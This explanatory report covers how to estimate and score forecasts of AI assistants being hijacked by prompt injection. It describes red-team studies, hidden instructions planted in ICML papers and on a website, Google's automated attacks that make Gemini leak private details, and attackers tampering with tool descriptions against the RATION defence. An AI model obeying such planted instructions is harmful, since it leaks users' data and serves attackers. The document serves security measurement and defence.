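Scoring the forecast later also requires a single probability. If the yearly rate is λ, the chance of at least one harmful hijack in a year is 1 − e^(−λ). Averaging this chance over all the draws gives 2.6%, about fourteen times the 0.19% that the middle rate implies. The average is higher because a few high draws raise it, as they did in the FAIR example.

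The simulation also treats the three inputs as unrelated. If attackers send more poisoned emails when those emails work, a high success rate will tend to come with a high encounter rate. If the logarithms of the two rates have a correlation of 0.5, the top of the range rises from 0.13 to 0.30 a year.

### Which input to measure first

The high end of the range is about 4,500 times the low end. The next table shows how far that ratio would fall if the owner learned one input exactly.

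| Input known exactly | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|
| None | 4,500 |
| Share of successes that cause harm | 4,000 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1,100 |
| Share of emails carrying an attack | 120 |

Even a perfect red-team test would leave a thousandfold range in the estimate. With this attacker, the owner would learn more from searching a sample of the assistant's mail for attacks.

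Red-team tests become the best way to narrow the estimate if an attacker wants this particular firm's documents and has practised on the same model. Suppose the attacker sends between 3 and 30 emails, each with a 1% to 30% chance of hijacking the agent, and between 40% and 90% of successful hijacks cause harm. The same calculation gives between 0.04 and 2.5 expected harmful hijacks, and about a 35% chance of at least one. The success rate, which red-team tests measure, now accounts for about two thirds of the uncertainty, as the encounter rate did for the untargeted attacker.

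The 35% applies only if such an attacker appears. A 1% chance of that during the year raises the overall chance of a harmful hijack from 2.6% to 2.9%, and a 20% chance raises it to about 9%. A dentist and a defence contractor could reasonably give estimates that far apart for identical assistants.

### Scoring the forecast

The most common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, defines as the average of (p − o)². Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is better for both scores, and forecasters get their best expected score on either by reporting the probability they believe.

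Suppose 20 out of 1,000 assistants are harmfully hijacked in a year, and each of four forecasters had given every assistant the same probability.

| Forecast for each assistant | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0200 | infinite |
| 0.2% | 0.0199 | 0.126 |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 20% | 0.0520 | 0.251 |

All four forecasts easily beat the 0.25, even the one that is ten times too high, so beating it means little when events are rare. The Brier score also barely separates the correct forecast from one that is ten times too low or from a forecast of 0%. The logarithmic score separates them clearly and suits hijacking better, but a single surprise can dominate it. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong once gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

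A score reflects both calibration and how well the forecasts separate risky assistants from safe ones. To check calibration alone, analysts draw a reliability diagram. They group forecasts of similar size, then plot each group's average forecast against how often the predicted event happened. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Most hijacking forecasts would fall in the bottom left corner, where 0.1% and 1% look the same, so the diagram needs logarithmic axes and a margin of error on every point.

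### Five events in 5,000 tasks

The margin of error is wide when a test produces only a few hijacks. Suppose a developer forecasts one hijack per 1,000 tasks, then runs 5,000 tasks and sees exactly the five hijacks the forecast implies. Any true rate from about 0.03% to 0.23% would fit that result, so the forecast could be three times too high or less than half the true rate. Getting to within about 20% would again take around 100 hijacks, or 100,000 tasks at the forecast rate.

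Checking a yearly forecast against many firms at once is a weak test of calibration, because the firms' forecasts can share the same error. If the owners of 1,000 similar assistants all used the estimate above, each would forecast a 2.6% chance, which implies 26 harmful hijacks among them. But they would all rely on the same guess about how many poisoned emails are in circulation, so if it were wrong, every forecast would be wrong. By the estimate's own ranges, the count would most likely be around 2 and could plausibly be anything from 0 to 120. One year's count would therefore reveal a lot about the true rate but little about whether the forecasters are calibrated. Testing calibration would take many forecasts with unrelated errors, about different products, attackers and years.

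### Predicting a test before it runs

Forecasters can check their calibration faster by predicting test results, because attacks succeed much more often in tests than hijacks occur in ordinary use. Before a red team starts, a forecaster could give a 90% range for its success rate. After 40 such tests, about 36 of the ranges should contain the measured rate. If only 30 do, the ranges were too narrow.

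The Forecasting Research Institute has used this design in biology. Its paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. While the trial was running, the institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts to predict the result. It also asked them to record how each possible result would change their view of the risk. A red team could ask forecasters to do the same, since a test may not be worth running if nobody expects its result to change their mind.

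Developers can also predict the result of a large test from a small one, as SABER did for repeated jailbreak attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried this with questions meant to draw out instructions for making dangerous substances. The researchers measured each question's probability of getting a harmful answer, even when it was far too small to show up in a few tries. They converted each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p) and used the ten highest scores to fit a straight line describing how quickly questions became rarer as the score rose. They then extended the line to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the most dangerous question in a much larger set.

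Of the forecasts that used 900 questions to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten. But in tests of the single most dangerous question, the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler lognormal forecast.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar check on 309 questions, each reworded 25 times. Estimates from 30% of the 7,725 versions reliably predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a very risky one. This was easier than predicting new questions if rewordings of the same question fell on both sides of the split. Both studies also assume that later questions resemble earlier ones. Jones and colleagues state that their simulated adversary doesn't adapt, so their success is weak evidence of how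 well the forecasts would hold against an attacker who changes method.

### Predicting the next model's rate

An owner would like to predict how easily attackers will hijack a model that hasn't come out yet. The closest test of such predictions concerns jailbreaks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack 29 others in more than 600 pairings. Attacks succeeded less often the higher the target scored on a general knowledge test relative to the attacker, and the decline followed an S-shaped curve. The researchers fitted a curve to each family of models and tested it on models outside that family. The Qwen2.5 curve closely matched the results for Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models, but the other families' curves fit less well. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their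 test scores.

A curve based on general ability would probably predict hijacking less accurately. The Arena's results showed only a weak link between a model's ability and its resistance. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

The attacker can also change between measurements. In Anthropic's coding tests, Fable 5.1's hijacking rate was twenty times Mythos 5's, perhaps only because the automated attacker had improved. A fair forecast of the next model's rate therefore has to hold the attacker's version constant too.

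### How good are forecasters at AI security?

Forecasters' public record is short and mostly covers what AI can do to others, rather than the hijacking of AI agents. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted developments during 2025. Their median forecast for the best AI score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, was 62%, and the actual best score was 82%. They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier score for those three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by saying 50% every time, though three related questions are far too few to judge forecasters by.

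One rare event is even less informative. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before July 2026. The final forecast from 67 people was 4%, and no such attack happened. The forecast's Brier score was 0.0016. A forecast of 0.4% would have scored better, but nobody can tell from one outcome which was closer to the true probability. The 4% was also the last figure before the question closed, when there was hardly any time left for an attack.

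Researchers can test estimates on many more questions by using known benchmark results. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) has panels of language models estimate how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, then checks how often the true rate falls inside the panel's ranges. It separately tests whether a model has memorised the answers. The same design would work for published hijacking rates, and human experts could also take part.

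### Harmless injections in live systems

A laboratory test leaves out some of what happens in real use, such as a spam filter the vendor updated last week. Owners can test under real conditions by sending their own assistants harmless instructions, such as adding a particular label to a message, and counting how often the assistants obey. Because owners know how many instructions they sent, they can calculate a success rate, which they can't do from a count of real hijacks alone. If assistants obey 10 of 1,000 varied test emails, the success rate for emails of that kind is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. Even if criminals' emails worked equally often, the 4,500-fold range in the worked estimate would shrink only to about 1,300-fold, because the test doesn't measure how many poisoned emails arrive.

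ICML, a major machine-learning conference, ran the largest public trial for a different purpose, to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, telling any model that read it to include two phrases in its review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. The organisers found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, that showed the instruction had worked and came from reviewers who had agreed not to use models. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

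This shows that planted instructions work at scale in ordinary use, but not how often. Most models followed them more than 80% of the time in advance tests. The rate in ordinary use is unknown because nobody knows how many times reviewers gave a paper to a model. If they did so 1,000 times, the instructions worked 80% of the time, but if it was 5,000 times, they worked only 16% of the time. Reviewers could also delete the phrases, and the method was public for most of the review period.

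A small trial on a personal website had the same difficulty. In *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), pages carried hidden text for 11 days in April, asking AI visitors to contact an address and give two pieces of information. Of the 48 outside requests in the log, 11 followed the instruction in part and none followed it completely. Most requests came from crawlers and scanners, not assistants working for a user, so 11 in 48 isn't an estimate for any agent somebody might deploy.

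Both trials met objections. The website experiment ended after someone reported the site to its hosting company. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the researcher Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that won't solve the larger problems of peer review, while Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, defends them as feasible. A firm that tests its own assistants with its staff's knowledge avoids much of this opposition, as with the fake phishing emails that many employers already send.

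Testers can also use real software without involving real users. *GitInject* (2026) creates temporary GitHub projects and runs actual automated workflows in them, whereas most benchmarks only simulate the agent's tools. This shows how the real software behaves, and nobody is harmed if an attack works.

### How Google uses its estimates

Companies already rely on numbers that are far from calibrated probabilities. Google says it estimates the risk from prompt injection, and the paper by Shi and colleagues explains what it measures. Automated attackers run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Each searches for a single text that makes the model leak private details whatever the user's conversation contains.

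The researchers generate 2,000 invented conversations and let the attacker practise on some of them. They then measure how often its text works on 500 others. In every scenario, at least one of three attack methods succeeded on more than 70% of the unseen conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences. Using unseen conversations makes this a fair test of whether an attack works on new people, which matters for an attacker who sends one email to thousands. Reporting the best of up to 20 texts inflates the figure slightly. If 20 texts each truly worked 70% of the time, the highest-scoring one would reach about 74% on 500 conversations by chance.

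The rate that Shi and colleagues measure is the middle input of the worked estimate, for a skilled attacker. They assume that the assistant always retrieves the poisoned email, and they test the model without the safeguards that Google's products add. Their rate therefore isn't a Gemini user's chance of being hijacked, but engineers can use it to compare one version of the model with the next.

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a later process that includes the safeguards. Google collects new attacks from its red teams, outside researchers and public reports, and generates variants of them. It then runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each defence. Halving the success rate is a reason to keep a filter, even if both rates would be quite different for real attacks. But the filter may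 not halve the success rate of attacks that nobody has catalogued, and Gavish gives no rates that an outsider could check.

### RATION and the meaning of "risk"

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the AI search company Perplexity, describes another system, which uses numbers to limit an agent while it works. The system starts with limits stated in the user's request, such as who may receive an email. It adds limits from past attack-free runs of similar tasks: a list of the tools used, and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of those calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text processed. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the past runs. When an agent reaches a threshold, it has to reconsider its next action, and the threshold then rises by half.

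On the DTap benchmark, RATION cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, and agents under attack completed 69.1% of their users' tasks, up from 65.7%. Much of the protection came from the plain rules rather than the running counts. In DTap's telecom tasks, the user's limits and the tool list cut the rate from 42.3% to 6.4%, and adding the thresholds did not change it. On AgentDyn, however, the thresholds lowered the rate from 5.9% to 1.4%.

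Attackers who knew about RATION and could practise against it raised the telecom rate from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All their successes came from tampering with the descriptions of the agent's tools, which Du and colleagues had assumed were safe. Once the researchers protected the descriptions, the practised attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time.

Du and colleagues call these running counts risks, but none of them is a probability of hijacking. An agent can leak a passport number in a single email, which barely adds to any count, and a legitimate but complicated task can exceed all three thresholds. By design, about one ordinary run in 20 exceeds each threshold. If one run in 100,000 involves a hijack and every hijack exceeds a given threshold, only about one in 5,000 of the runs above it is a hijack.

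The thresholds can still be useful, because a false alarm requires little more than a second look. They also don't need to be precise. When Du and colleagues moved them from the 80th percentile to the highest value in the past runs, the attack success rate changed by less than one percentage point. To turn a count into a probability, Du and colleagues would need to know how many of the real runs with that count were hijacked. That would require the same records of confirmed hijacks that the yearly estimate lacks.
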